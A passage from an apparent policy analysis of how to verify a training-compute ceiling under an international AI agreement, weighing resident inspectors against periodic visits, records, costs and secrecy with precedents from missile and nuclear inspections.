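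The case for resident inspectors depends heavily on an agreement's compute ceiling, and also on the size of the site. A million H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^26 in 28 hours, so a visiting schedule that suits a site today could be useless after the site expands.

The figures for evenly spaced visits overstate the chance that a visit coincides with a run if the operator knows the dates. The operator could start an 11.6-day run the day after a quarterly visit and finish 11 weeks before the next one. Random visits prevent this, but they are less likely to coincide with a run than evenly spaced visits whose dates the operator doesn't know. If random visits averaged one a week, there would be an 81 percent chance of at least one during that run, and the operator could not improve its odds by choosing a start date. With 18 random visits a year, the number New START allowed for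 a whole country, the chance would be 43 percent if inspectors spent them all on one data center.

An inspector who is present may still not recognise the run, which lowers these figures. If the inspector recognises it half the time, quarterly visits would catch about 6 percent of the 11.6-day runs. Weekly visits would catch about two-thirds, because most runs would span two visits and give the inspector a second look. That assumes the two looks are independent. An inspector who missed the signs the first time because the operator had disguised them well would probably miss them a week later too.

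Without instruments, a resident inspector, like a visiting one, has little chance of recognising training on a fully connected cluster, and staying longer does not change that.

An operator could also spread a run of 10^24 FLOP over 1,000 of the chips for 11.6 days. An inspector who visited quarterly would be 100 times as likely to be present during the run, but would have to find it among 99,000 chips doing permitted work.

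Resident inspectors do not always provide continuous monitoring. One inspector who worked five eight-hour shifts a week would be on duty for at least part of about a third of 2.8-hour runs that started at random times, and would miss any that the operator scheduled for the middle of the night. To cover every hour, inspectors would need to work in shifts around the clock, as at Votkinsk, or use instruments that record when no one is on duty.

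### What advance notice does

Hosts often want notice of a visit so that they can protect secrets. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) studied this problem for a uranium enrichment plant planned in Ohio. Gordon and colleagues noted that one approach would need no significant notice because plant staff would carry the instruments into the sensitive area and the inspector would never enter it.

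At a data center, advance notice matters most for short runs. With 24 hours' warning, an operator could finish a 2.8-hour run before the inspector arrived, or postpone it. If the operator could not interrupt a longer run, notice would shorten the period in which a visit could catch it. Two days' notice would reduce the quarterly visitor's chance of catching the 11.6-day run from 13 percent to about 10 percent.

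But operators can usually interrupt training. Developers routinely save copies of a model during a run so that they can resume after a fault, and an operator could pause before a visit and resume from a saved copy afterward. If inspectors came every week, gave one day's notice and stayed one day, the operator would lose two days in seven, and the 11.6-day run would take about 16 days. The inspectors would slow the run but not detect it, unless they could find traces of what the chips had done before the visit.

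A resident inspector is already on site, so the operator gets no notice of an arrival. The operator can still learn the inspector's routine, so random rounds matter for the same reason that random visits do.

### When even a resident is too late

Recognising a violation is useful only if somebody can respond. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, made this point about START in *Verification Technologies* (1990), while the treaty was still under negotiation. It reported that Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed that verification should at least detect militarily significant violations in time for corrective action, but agreed less on what counted as significant.

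A resident inspector at a data center has to notice something odd, rule out an innocent explanation and report it. Officials then have to decide what to do, and somebody has to switch off the chips. If this took 24 hours, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, nearly nine times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be less than a tenth complete by then, so inspectors would have a good chance of stopping it.

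If an agreement sets a low ceiling on the total computation in a run, it has to make prohibited runs slower before inspectors can help. It could do this by limiting the links between chips. The largest number of chips it can safely allow to work together is the ceiling divided by the product of one chip's speed and the time needed for detection and response.

If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and inspectors need a week, the limit on group size is about 1,650 H100s. The limit falls to about 129 with visits every 90 days and about 32 with yearly visits. The groups of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest would therefore just fit quarterly visits but leave no time for a response. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would permit groups 100 times as large.

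This arithmetic favours visits over residents only while the limits stay in place. An operator who removed them just after a visit could run the cluster at full speed until the next one, so residents or instruments would still have to monitor the cables and settings between visits.

### Records that cover the gaps

Periodic inspectors don't have to be on site during a run to detect it if they can trust a complete record of what the chips have done since the last visit. With visits 90 days apart, they can examine any of the 2,160 hours in between, including those of a three-hour run. The length of the run then has almost no effect on whether they can find it. Detection depends on whether the record is complete and accurate, and whether the inspectors recognise the run in it.

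The IAEA already combines periodic visits with monitoring between them. An article in the IAEA Bulletin on its inspections in the early 1980s describes "containment and surveillance" measures, such as seals and cameras, that inspectors rely on to monitor nuclear material while they are away.

Gordon and colleagues examined when an inspector could trust monitoring equipment. They considered having a plant employee carry a camera and recorder around the building in a sequence the inspector dictated. They rejected this as impracticable because the plant would control the equipment and could misrepresent its location or what it was measuring. They preferred fixed cameras that inspectors could check themselves, with built-in emergency power in case the main supply failed or was deliberately cut.

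The same reasoning applies to a data center's logs. A log that the operator keeps and hands over at each visit, however detailed, is only a declaration unless inspectors can vouch for the device that recorded it.

If the protection on stored evidence fails between visits, periodic inspectors can lose the evidence for the whole interval. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) describes this risk at enrichment plants, where inspectors stored uranium samples on site until the end of the accounting period. If the seal on the storage cabinet broke, by accident or through tampering, the inspectors could no longer vouch for any sample in the batch.

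If inspectors find a broken seal on a quarterly visit to a data center, they may be unable to account for up to 90 days of computing, during which 100,000 H100s can perform almost 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A resident inspector who checked the seal every day would reduce the gap to one day and about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a large improvement if the limit on a run is 10^25 FLOP or more, but if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, even one unaccounted day could conceal several prohibited runs.

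Residents would also find violations sooner. An inspector who visited every 90 days and read perfect records would learn of a short prohibited training run an average of 45 days after it happened. By then, the operator could have copied the model many times. A resident who read the same records each morning would usually know within a day.

Equipment that sends its readings out of the building could provide much of that early warning without a resident inspector. Gordon and colleagues mention RECOVER, short for "remote continual verification", a system that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had developed to check distant instruments. They describe a method that no inspectorate had yet used, in which plant staff would maintain sealed instruments and inspectors would check them remotely. Somebody would still have to investigate a remote alarm, and a resident inspector could get there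 in minutes.

Trusted records would therefore remove most of a resident inspector's advantage in detecting runs. But until suitable recorders work at data centers, the case for residents is stronger, because visiting inspectors would have to rely on the operator's own logs for the days they missed.

### How late is too late?

The IAEA faces the same question with nuclear material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency's "conversion time" is roughly the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the parts of a bomb, not counting transport or final assembly. The estimate assumes the state has planned every step to succeed with as little risk of discovery as possible. A "timeliness detection goal" is the target time for detecting a diversion of a particular kind of material, and the agency uses these goals to decide how often to inspect.

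A state could use highly enriched uranium directly in a bomb but would have to enrich low-enriched uranium further first. Boyer and colleagues calculate that enriching uranium from 3.5 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent takes about a third of the work needed to reach 90 percent from natural uranium. Even this smaller amount of work gives inspectors some time, which helps explain why the IAEA planned a constant presence at the Rokkasho plutonium plant but relies on occasional visits at plants that make low-enriched uranium.

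Training has no similar delay after the violation, because the operator can use the model on the same chips as soon as the run ends. The time available for detection is therefore roughly the length of the run. By the IAEA's logic, a site that can break the rule in 2.8 hours needs continuous monitoring and a very fast response, while monthly visits could be enough for a site that needs 116 days. An AI agreement could also give inspectors more time by limiting the links between chips, much as nuclear inspectors have more time when a plant holds only low-enriched uranium.

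The IAEA does not require certainty either. In an example from Boyer and colleagues, a large enrichment plant handles 1,610 cylinders of uranium a year, and inspectors measure 406 of them. This gives them a 50 percent chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the amount that concerns the agency. An even chance of exposure might deter a government that had much to lose. OTA likewise argued that deterring cheating may take less than proving it impossible.

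But a 50 percent chance of stopping a run is a weak safeguard if a single successful run could be catastrophic, as the MIRI draft assumes. Random visits may satisfy people who mainly want to discourage violations, but those who think one violation could be irreversible will also want resident inspectors and hardware limits.

### The choice at centrifuge plants

The closest precedent for choosing how often inspectors should enter a sensitive building comes from uranium enrichment. A centrifuge plant passes uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning cylinders, linked in groups called cascades, to increase the share of uranium-235. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Engineers could reconfigure a large plant fairly easily, and it could then begin producing highly enriched uranium in less than a day. The owners also kept the machines' design secret, for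 commercial reasons and to stop other countries from copying them.

Gas centrifuge enrichment plants were hard to inspect for reasons that data center operators would recognise. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, writes that disputes, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade. An IAEA working group that met in Vienna in 1972 concentrated on techniques that inspectors could use outside the cascade area.

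In November 1980, six governments with centrifuge technology, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle the matter. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

Gordon and colleagues wrote their study as an American contribution. They divided the planned Ohio plant into areas such as the cascade floor, the overhead crane bays and the roof, and asked what inspectors could measure and how much secret technology they would see from each. They considered 290 combinations of instrument, purpose, location and way of working, and judged 171 irrelevant, 26 impracticable and 9 ineffective. They grouped the remaining 84 into 14 strategies, then narrowed these to 10 candidates.

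| Approach | Estimated entry by inspectors |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry portable radiation instruments through the cascade area | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed radiation monitors in the cascade area | Quarterly to annually |
| Inspectors use both | Quarterly |
| Monitors on the roof or in openings through the walls | Little or none in normal use |
| Plant staff install or carry the instruments, and inspectors check them remotely | Little or none in normal use |

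Fixed instruments could thus replace many visits, as trusted recorders might at a data center. These were early estimates, and Gordon and colleagues warned that nobody had yet shown that the strategies would work. They added that the actual frequency of visits would depend on the reliability of the instruments, any delay in letting inspectors in, and the chance of detection that the agreement required. Even the strategies with almost no routine entry might need occasional visits to confirm that their assumptions still held.

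On 4 February 1983 the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". IAEA inspectors would enter the cascade areas a limited number of times, without warning, and carry out other checks outside them. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the aim as credible inspection that protected sensitive information and minimised the burden on operators.

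*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* gives the reasons for the choice. The project considered the approach effective and efficient, thought it minimised the risk of revealing secrets, and had defined it clearly enough to apply it equally to every country with the technology. During the visits, inspectors were to use a radiation test that showed only pass or fail, which limited what they could learn about the machines.

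None of the ten candidate American approaches kept an inspector in the cascade area permanently, and the reasons given in 1983 don't include a comparison of visits with permanent presence. Gordon and colleagues had set aside approaches that involved no access, and their paper came from one government. The project is therefore good evidence that governments with secrets to protect could accept surprise visits, but weaker evidence that such visits are better than resident inspectors.

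Occasional visits also suited centrifuge plants because misuse leaves physical evidence. Gordon and colleagues listed what inspectors might find inside, including altered pipes, extra stations for feeding in or withdrawing uranium, and stores of unexplained product or waste. Much of this would probably still be there days later. A training run at a data center, by contrast, may leave only files, which the operator can delete or move, so a surprise visit after the run could find nothing unless independent recorders had been working.

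The chosen approach also had a gap. According to Boyer and colleagues, it covered the production of highly enriched uranium and the diversion of declared material, but not a plant that secretly brought in undeclared uranium and removed the product. The IAEA later responded with random inspections and a "mailbox" system, which it tried out at a plant in Gronau, Germany. In 2009 the agency was still using the basic 1983 approach, with some improvements.

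Boyer and colleagues wanted to go further by putting unattended instruments on the pipes to measure the uranium's flow and enrichment continuously. In one version, inspectors would need to take only 24 samples for laboratory analysis, during four to six random inspections a year. Inspectors would also check that the instruments' readings were accurate. If recorders at data centers become reliable enough, an AI agreement could move from resident inspectors to a similar arrangement.

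Negotiations over the details continued after agreement on the principle. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a participant recalls still negotiating access under the project in 1985.

### How many inspections are enough?

OTA's 1990 report compared eight types of on-site inspection that an arms agreement might use. Several are one-off events, such as checking the initial declarations, watching the destruction of weapons or confirming that a site has closed. Three are directly relevant to the choice between resident inspectors and periodic visits.

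- Inspections of designated sites look for banned items at places named in the treaty. If they are frequent and thorough enough, they may push cheating to other sites, where it could be harder and more expensive.
- Inspections of suspect sites look for banned items elsewhere. OTA thought that an unlimited right to go anywhere at any time might help to deter cheating but would be impractical, largely because each side would have to expose or protect so many of its own sites.
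- Perimeter portal monitoring, in OTA's view, might suit places too sensitive for long or repeated visits inside, and inspectors could combine it with interior inspections.

At a missile plant, a permanent post at the gate could be less intrusive than repeated visits indoors. This advantage mostly disappears at a data center, because inspectors who stayed at the gate would learn little about training. A permanent presence that could detect a training run would probably reveal more to foreign inspectors than a gate post or a few visits a year.

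OTA found no way to calculate the right number of inspections, except in limited cases such as sampling missiles at declared bases. It wrote that more inspections would be better if all else were equal, but that this would never be the case. Each side had to weigh what it could learn from inspecting the other against the cost and risk of being inspected.

The percentages above are uncertain. The chance that a visit coincides with a run is simple to calculate, but the chance that an inspector recognises the run and the operator's willingness to take the risk are mostly guesses. The model is more reliable for ruling out bad arrangements than for choosing among good ones. For example, quarterly visits without trustworthy records could not enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP at a large, fully connected site, however skilled the inspectors were.

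### Hidden sites and scattered chips

Resident inspectors and routine visitors can't find a training run at a site they don't know about. Making declared sites harder to misuse also gives a determined government more reason to build a hidden one. OTA saw some benefit in pushing missile cheating to hidden sites, because a secret force would need its own factories, storage and maintenance, which satellites might notice. A secret training site would also need chips, electricity and skilled staff, but it could be small if the ceiling were low.

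Satellite imagery works best for monitoring the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, where analysts can identify substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling fans. Smaller data centers may be in existing buildings or city centres and have no clear visual signature. A site with 1,000 H100s could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within two weeks, but it would be far smaller than the sites the study covers.

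The chips could also be spread across many sites. The MIRI draft would allow groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, where no inspector would be present. One hundred full groups would contain 1,600 chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they could work together as efficiently as chips in one hall. Ordinary internet links would slow them down, probably by a lot, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the run would take only 72 days.

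An agreement would need other methods for this. Scher and colleagues propose combining intelligence work, supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. OTA recommended a similar mix for missiles, with checks at several stages from production to disposal, because a false story is harder to keep consistent when inspectors can compare it with evidence from many places. For chips, that would mean tracking them from the factory onward.

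The nuclear record suggests that governments may neglect the search for covert facilities. In a later report on the IAEA, OTA wrote that the agency had previously lacked both the political support and the resources to look for them. Political support was growing by then, but member states had still not provided enough money for the agency to search without weakening its other inspections.

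## What permanent monitoring would cost and how many sites it could cover

The best cost figures for resident inspectors come from the missile plants. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) lists what the United States spent to inspect at Votkinsk and to host inspectors at Magna. American consumer prices are now about two and a half times their 1990 level, so the table gives 1990 dollars with approximate 2026 dollars in brackets.

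| | Inspecting at Votkinsk | Hosting at Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up, once | $45–50 million ($113–125 million) | $105–110 million ($263–275 million) |
| Running, per year | $10–20 million ($25–50 million) | $20–30 million ($50–75 million) |
| American staff per three-week rotation | 30 | 50–60 |
| Staff cost per rotation | $600,000–700,000 ($1.5–1.8 million) | $750,000–1.25 million ($1.9–3.1 million) |
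| Transport per rotation | $45,000–80,000 ($110,000–200,000) | $60,000–160,000 ($150,000–400,000) |

Staff and transport at Votkinsk, with about 15 rotations a year, came to roughly $10–12 million in 1990 dollars, so people were the main running cost. The Congressional Budget Office put annual U.S. spending on INF Treaty inspections at $35–75 million, and the two gates made up at least two-thirds of that.

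Hosting inspections cost more than conducting them. The Soviet inspectors needed escorts whenever they left their quarters, interpreters on call at all hours, and security staff to protect them and stop them from spying. About $100 million of the set-up cost at Magna reportedly went on securing communications near the plant against eavesdropping, leaving $5–10 million for everything else. A host with no sensitive communications nearby might therefore pay far less. For future treaties, the office estimated that preparing an American site would cost $15–110 million.

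The CargoScan X-ray at Votkinsk cost about $40 million, including its development. Trembley (1990), in the Air Force thesis *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites*, reports that the rest of the monitoring system cost $12.4 million, excluding research and testing, and that deploying and running the site for the first year cost more than $10 million. American and Soviet aircraft carried in over 400 tons of equipment and supplies to set up the permanent facilities. Trembley concluded that American sites would have to import almost everything they consumed, because the Soviet economy could not reliably provide even ordinary food of the quality the Americans expected.

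### Why the estimates differ

The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, estimated that the two gates together cost the United States $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, or about $33 million today, according to *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996). The Congressional Budget Office's earlier estimate was much higher, at $30–50 million, or $75–125 million today.

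Uncounted labour probably explains much of the gap. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) warns that the accounts left out the salaries of full-time military staff, some full-time civilians and everyone on temporary duty. The Congressional Budget Office tried to count the full economic cost, as if a private firm had done the work. Its figure is the better guide for an AI agreement because the army could not supply the computer engineers needed.

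Krass found that inspections consistently cost less than officials had predicted. A 1992 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated the total cost of monitoring the INF Treaty at $490 million over its 13 years of inspections, compared with an earlier forecast of $641 million to $1.2 billion.

The forecasts for START were higher because the Congressional Budget Office expected four or five monitored plants in each country. In 1990 dollars, it estimated one-time costs of $410 million to $1.83 billion, mostly for destroying weapons and preparing gates, and yearly costs of $100–390 million, including $80–210 million for gate monitoring. In 2026 dollars, the totals are about $1.0–4.6 billion once and $250–975 million a year. The final treaty named only three plants. Krass thinks continuous monitoring lost favour as governments saw how much it cost for what it added. A year of monitoring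 at the two INF gates cost about ten times as much as a year's full quota of short visits.

Governments may also find it hard to use fewer inspectors than a treaty allows. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* reports that two newly ratified treaties on nuclear tests were expected to cost the United States an extra $100 million over three years, although both countries had kept to the limits for 15 years without on-site checks. A Pentagon official said that if the United States did not use all its inspection rights, some people would say it wasn't serious about verification. If an AI agreement allowed resident inspectors at every site, governments could face the same pressure to send them.

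### Staffing one data center

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for leave, illness and training. The number of posts a data center needs is a matter of judgement. The following estimate assumes a site with 100,000 H100s and inspectors working in pairs, as the Americans did at Votkinsk.

| Job | Posts held around the clock | People |
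|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2 | 10 |
| Machine hall, including repairs | 2 | 10 |
| Cameras and alarms | 1 | 5 |
| Interpreting | 1 | 5 |
| Equipment technicians, daytime | – | 4 |
| Team leader, deputy and two analysts | – | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 38 |

A staff of 38 is close to the 30 residents at Votkinsk, who watched one gate and had no access to the plant. Rotation would raise the number on the payroll. The Congressional Budget Office counted two paid days for each day on site, to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. Doubling 38 gives 76, but this counts some leave twice, so the payroll would probably fall between 38 and 76.

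Each person would cost roughly $456,000 a year, including living expenses and overtime, at the office's contractor rate of $500 a day in 1990, or about $1,250 now. The payroll would be $17–35 million a year, before travel and equipment. This is consistent with the $25–50 million a year that Votkinsk would cost today. Inspectors at a data center could buy their food locally, but people who understand computer clusters might have to be paid more than the contractors of 1990.

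At Magna's ratio, the host would also need 63 to 76 escorts and other local staff for 38 foreign inspectors. A site outside the United States and China might have to receive a team from each of the two countries, since the MIRI draft relies on inspectors from both.

A cheaper arrangement, modeled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, would put two people at each site. At the same daily rate, they would cost about $0.9 million a year per site. They could check seals and follow up alarms during working hours, but instruments alone would monitor the site for most of the week. A corps of 150, about the number of residents the NRC has, could cover 75 data centers this way, but only about four with full teams of 38.

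GAO concluded that a government needs to identify and hire inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, which requires funding before ratification. Fully staffed monitoring at ten data centers would require 380 to 760 people on the inspecting side alone, many of them with technical skills that AI companies also want.

### The price of chips and of idle time

Scher and colleagues use a 2025 price of about $31,250 per H100, so 100,000 of them cost $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, they cost the owner $780 million a year, excluding the building, power supply and electricity.

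The next table compares this with monitoring at $75–125 million a year, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for inspecting at one gate and hosting inspectors at another. That amount is roughly what both governments together would spend on one site.

| H100s at the site | Price of the chips | Chip cost per year | Monitoring as a share of chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $31 billion | $7.8 billion | 1–1.6% |
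| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | $780 million | 10–16% |
| 10,000 | $310 million | $78 million | 96–160% |
| 1,000 | $31 million | $7.8 million | About 10 to 16 times |

These cost shares are too low for the largest site, which would need more people in the hall, and too high for the smallest. Staffing still does not shrink in proportion to the site, because a gate needs someone on duty whether there are 1,000 chips behind it or 100,000. Permanent teams are affordable at the largest data centers, but at a site with 10,000 chips they could cost as much as the chips.

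Interruptions could cost the operator more than the inspectors cost either government. Each day that 100,000 chips stand idle wastes about $2.1 million of their value, not counting lost profit, so 12 idle days would cost as much as the low estimate for a year of inspectors at Votkinsk. A two-week shutdown to fit recorders would cost about $30 million. A permanent 5 percent slowdown, perhaps from waiting for inspectors to watch repairs, would cost $39 million a year.

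The missile plants are a poor guide to the cost of disruption at a data center. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that disruption at a factory would cost between $100,000 and $5 million, including compensation to private owners for lost output. In today's money, the upper figure would cover about six days at the data center.

The largest potential losses come from the limits that would make inspection work. The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Doing so would cost this operator about $64 million a month. If wiring limits cut the hall's useful output by a tenth, they would cost $78 million a year. Paying for more inspectors or better recorders would be worthwhile if it kept the chips running.

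Governments would also not get the kind of savings that helped justify the missile treaties. According to Krass, GAO estimated that giving up the banned missiles saved the United States $219 million in 1988 and $240 million in 1989, so the INF Treaty more than paid for its inspections. Private companies own most of the large AI data centers, and limiting the use of these centers would not reduce any military budget.

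### How many large sites are there?

No complete public list of data centers exists. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), some companies publish their locations, and outside groups compile lists of varying quality from permits, news reports and other open sources. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the largest American sites using satellite images and permits. Public information is therefore better for large sites in the United States than for smaller sites or those in other countries, so a count of all sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be unreliable.

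The identifiable sites are very large. FAS treats 50 to 100 megawatts as the minimum for a "hyperscale" data center, which is enough to power about 38,000 to 77,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. Meta's one-gigawatt Hyperion site, announced in July 2025, could power about 770,000, and more H100-equivalents if Meta fitted newer, more efficient chips. FAS also shows images of large data centers in China, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, so an agreement would have to cover more than the two leading countries.

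Every million H100-equivalents can fill at most 10 sites of 100,000 each, 100 sites of 10,000, or 1,000 sites of 1,000. If their owners split them into groups of 16, there would be 62,500 groups. The number of inspectors needed therefore depends less on how many chips exist than on how widely they are spread out.

Staffing quickly becomes a problem. A team of 30 residents spends 10,950 person-days a year on site. In 1994, according to Krass, IAEA inspectors spent about 9,500 person-days at all the nuclear facilities they monitored, including 170 power reactors and 158 research reactors. The IAEA's annual budget for this work was about $70 million, or roughly $155 million in today's dollars. That would cover the inspecting side's costs at three to six data centers.

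The IAEA's budget had barely changed since 1984, after inflation, while the agency took on about ten more facilities a year. Inspection days fell by nearly 14 percent between 1990 and 1994, and the share of facilities where the IAEA fully met its goals dropped from 83 to 68 percent. Data centers are spreading much faster than nuclear reactors did, so an AI inspectorate with a fixed budget would fall behind sooner.

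### The 16-chip rule and consolidation

The MIRI draft would cover far more sites than resident inspectors could staff. It prohibits groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so a university laboratory with 17 H100s would have to accept monitoring, give up a chip or move the cluster to a monitored facility. The laboratory's chips would be worth about $530,000, only slightly more than one contract inspector would cost in a year.

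Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments locate existing chips and consolidate them in fewer places. If owners kept a million chips in rooms of 100, inspectors would have 10,000 sites to watch. Moving all the chips into halls of 100,000 would leave ten sites, which the inspecting side could staff for $250–500 million a year.

Consolidating chips in one hall makes them cheaper to guard, but a government that seized the hall could produce a prohibited model much sooner. A hall of 100,000 connected chips can exceed the draft's ceiling in less than three hours, while 100 chips would need almost four months. Keeping the chips in small groups within the hall, with only slow links between the groups, would reduce this danger and preserve most of the saving on inspectors.

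It also concentrates control over computing. Scher and colleagues say an authoritarian government could abuse parts of their plan, including centralised AI infrastructure, but they think an unrestricted race to build more powerful AI carries a greater risk of authoritarian abuse.

### Residents at some sites, visits at others

Tiered coverage would put residents at the largest sites and rely on visits and instruments elsewhere. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of one short-notice visit by ten inspectors to a base in Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union at $22,000–115,000 in 1990, or about $55,000–290,000 in today's dollars. At that rate, even weekly visits would cost $3–15 million a year per site, well below the $25–50 million for a permanent team.

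The example here is a hypothetical two million H100-equivalents spread over 560 sites. The costs below cover the inspecting side's staff and travel, but not recorders or other equipment.

| Sites | Coverage | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with 100,000 chips each | Permanent teams | $250–500 million |
| 50 with 10,000 each | Recorders and quarterly visits | $11–58 million |
| 500 with 1,000 each | Remote instruments and one random visit a year | $28–144 million |
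| All 560 | | About $290–700 million |

Permanent teams at all 560 sites would cost $14–28 billion a year. The chips would cost their owners about $16 billion a year over a four-year life, so the full programme could cost more than the computing it monitored. The tiered version would add only 2 to 4.5 percent to the cost of that computing.

The cheap tiers depend on instruments that are not yet proven at data centers. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling, quarterly visits alone would almost certainly miss a prohibited run, so the 50 middle-sized sites would also need recorders, slow links between small groups of chips, or resident inspectors. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed it, so a few visits a year would be enough.

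It would therefore make more sense to assign resident inspectors by how quickly a site could exceed the ceiling than by a fixed number of chips. An operator could then move to a cheaper tier by limiting the connections in its hall, which would save it money if it paid for the inspectors.

Tiers based only on size can also send inspectors to the wrong places. Krass reports that the IAEA assigned inspections by the amount of nuclear material, so it spent 60 percent of its inspection budget in Germany and Japan and at least 85 percent in countries that posed almost no risk of building a bomb. Meanwhile, its inspectors missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Size is a better guide for AI, since the largest data centers could break a training limit fastest. But an inspectorate that spent its whole budget on permanent teams at ten well-known sites could not make random visits to the other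 550 or follow up reports of undeclared sites.

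## Whether governments and operators would accept it

Governments tend to be more willing to demand inspections than to accept them on their own territory. In 1987 American negotiators asked for the right to inspect suspected missile sites almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. They dropped the demand that summer, once Soviet officials seemed willing to accept it, partly because American agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. At the missile plants, the two sides settled for inspectors who stayed outside. Inspectors at a data center would have to go inside, so the host would be taking a greater risk.

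### Model weights and trade secrets

An AI company's most valuable property is stored in the data center as files, which are easy to copy. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their own draft treaty could leak sensitive information.

The technical body's staff would work under supervision when reviewing the code and data for each declared training run. A log would record what they opened, and they could not copy anything. These rules would make it harder to steal a file, but they could not stop an engineer who had read the code from remembering a training method. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to read the code closely before approving a run.

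The draft is also inconsistent about who can access finished models. The technical body can demand a copy of any model trained above 10^22 FLOP. Under Article XIII, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, without filtering. If that includes model weights, an American company's model could reach the Chinese government. Scher and colleagues presumably want Article XIII to prevail, but a company would want the draft to say so before accepting it.

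The best precedent for protecting technical secrets is at centrifuge plants, where inspectors use a radiation test that shows only pass or fail. Recorders that give inspectors only hashes of a data center's traffic would similarly limit what inspectors see. The governments involved needed just over two years of joint talks to agree on the centrifuge approach. Nobody has yet shown that the data center recorders work.

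A cap on training might make some secrets less valuable, since nobody could legally use them for a larger run. But a rival could use them immediately if the agreement collapsed, so companies would probably guard them almost as closely as before.

### Spying under cover of inspection

The clearest example of spying through an inspectorate comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission searched the country for banned weapons, using many experts on loan from governments. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post (*U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.*) that American intelligence had used the commission's remote camera network to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body, which employed its inspectors directly.

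Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the report showed that the complaint was at least partly true. Inspectors at a data center would have even more opportunity to spy, because they would attach their recorders to cables that carry the operator's data.

To guard against this, the INF Treaty let the host escort inspectors, reject individual inspectors, and examine every piece of their equipment. These safeguards seem to have worked fairly well at the missile plants, but the right to examine equipment contributed to the long delay over the CargoScan X-ray. A data center operator could use the same right to keep recorders out for months while its chips kept running. The MIRI draft's rule that unverifiable chips must stay off would remove the incentive to delay.

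Escorts can monitor what inspectors do more easily than they can control inspectors' conversations. Resident inspectors would meet the same engineers every day, and the draft encourages those engineers to report violations. It voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop them and offers them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues considered adding payments but noted that these might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A government might see the offer of asylum the same way.

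### Workloads a host will not show

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through "managed access", which lets a host limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection. Under Part X of its Verification Annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so states have tried these rules only in exercises.

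The host of an inspection at a chemical plant can log off its computers without hiding the chemicals, but at a data center inspectors need to check the computers themselves, so even a small exemption would matter. If the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s could withhold 5 percent of them from inspection, those 5,000 chips could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days.

A dispute in Brazil suggests how operators could cover equipment and still allow inspections. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, citing trade secrets. After months of talks, the two sides agreed that the centrifuges could stay covered while inspectors checked the pipes and valves around them. A data center operator could cover its servers but leave the cables and the inspectors' recorders in view. This would protect the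 hardware's design, but inspectors would still need trustworthy recordings to learn what the chips were doing.

The delay before entry is another weakness. Under the Convention, a host can wait up to 108 hours after a challenge team reaches the country before letting it into the site. Chemicals may leave traces for longer than that, but an operator could delete a model's files in minutes. The MIRI draft shortens the wait to 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site. The searches would help catch someone removing chips, but neither measure would prevent deletion. Resident inspectors would avoid the delay only if the host had already agreed to let them into the relevant rooms.

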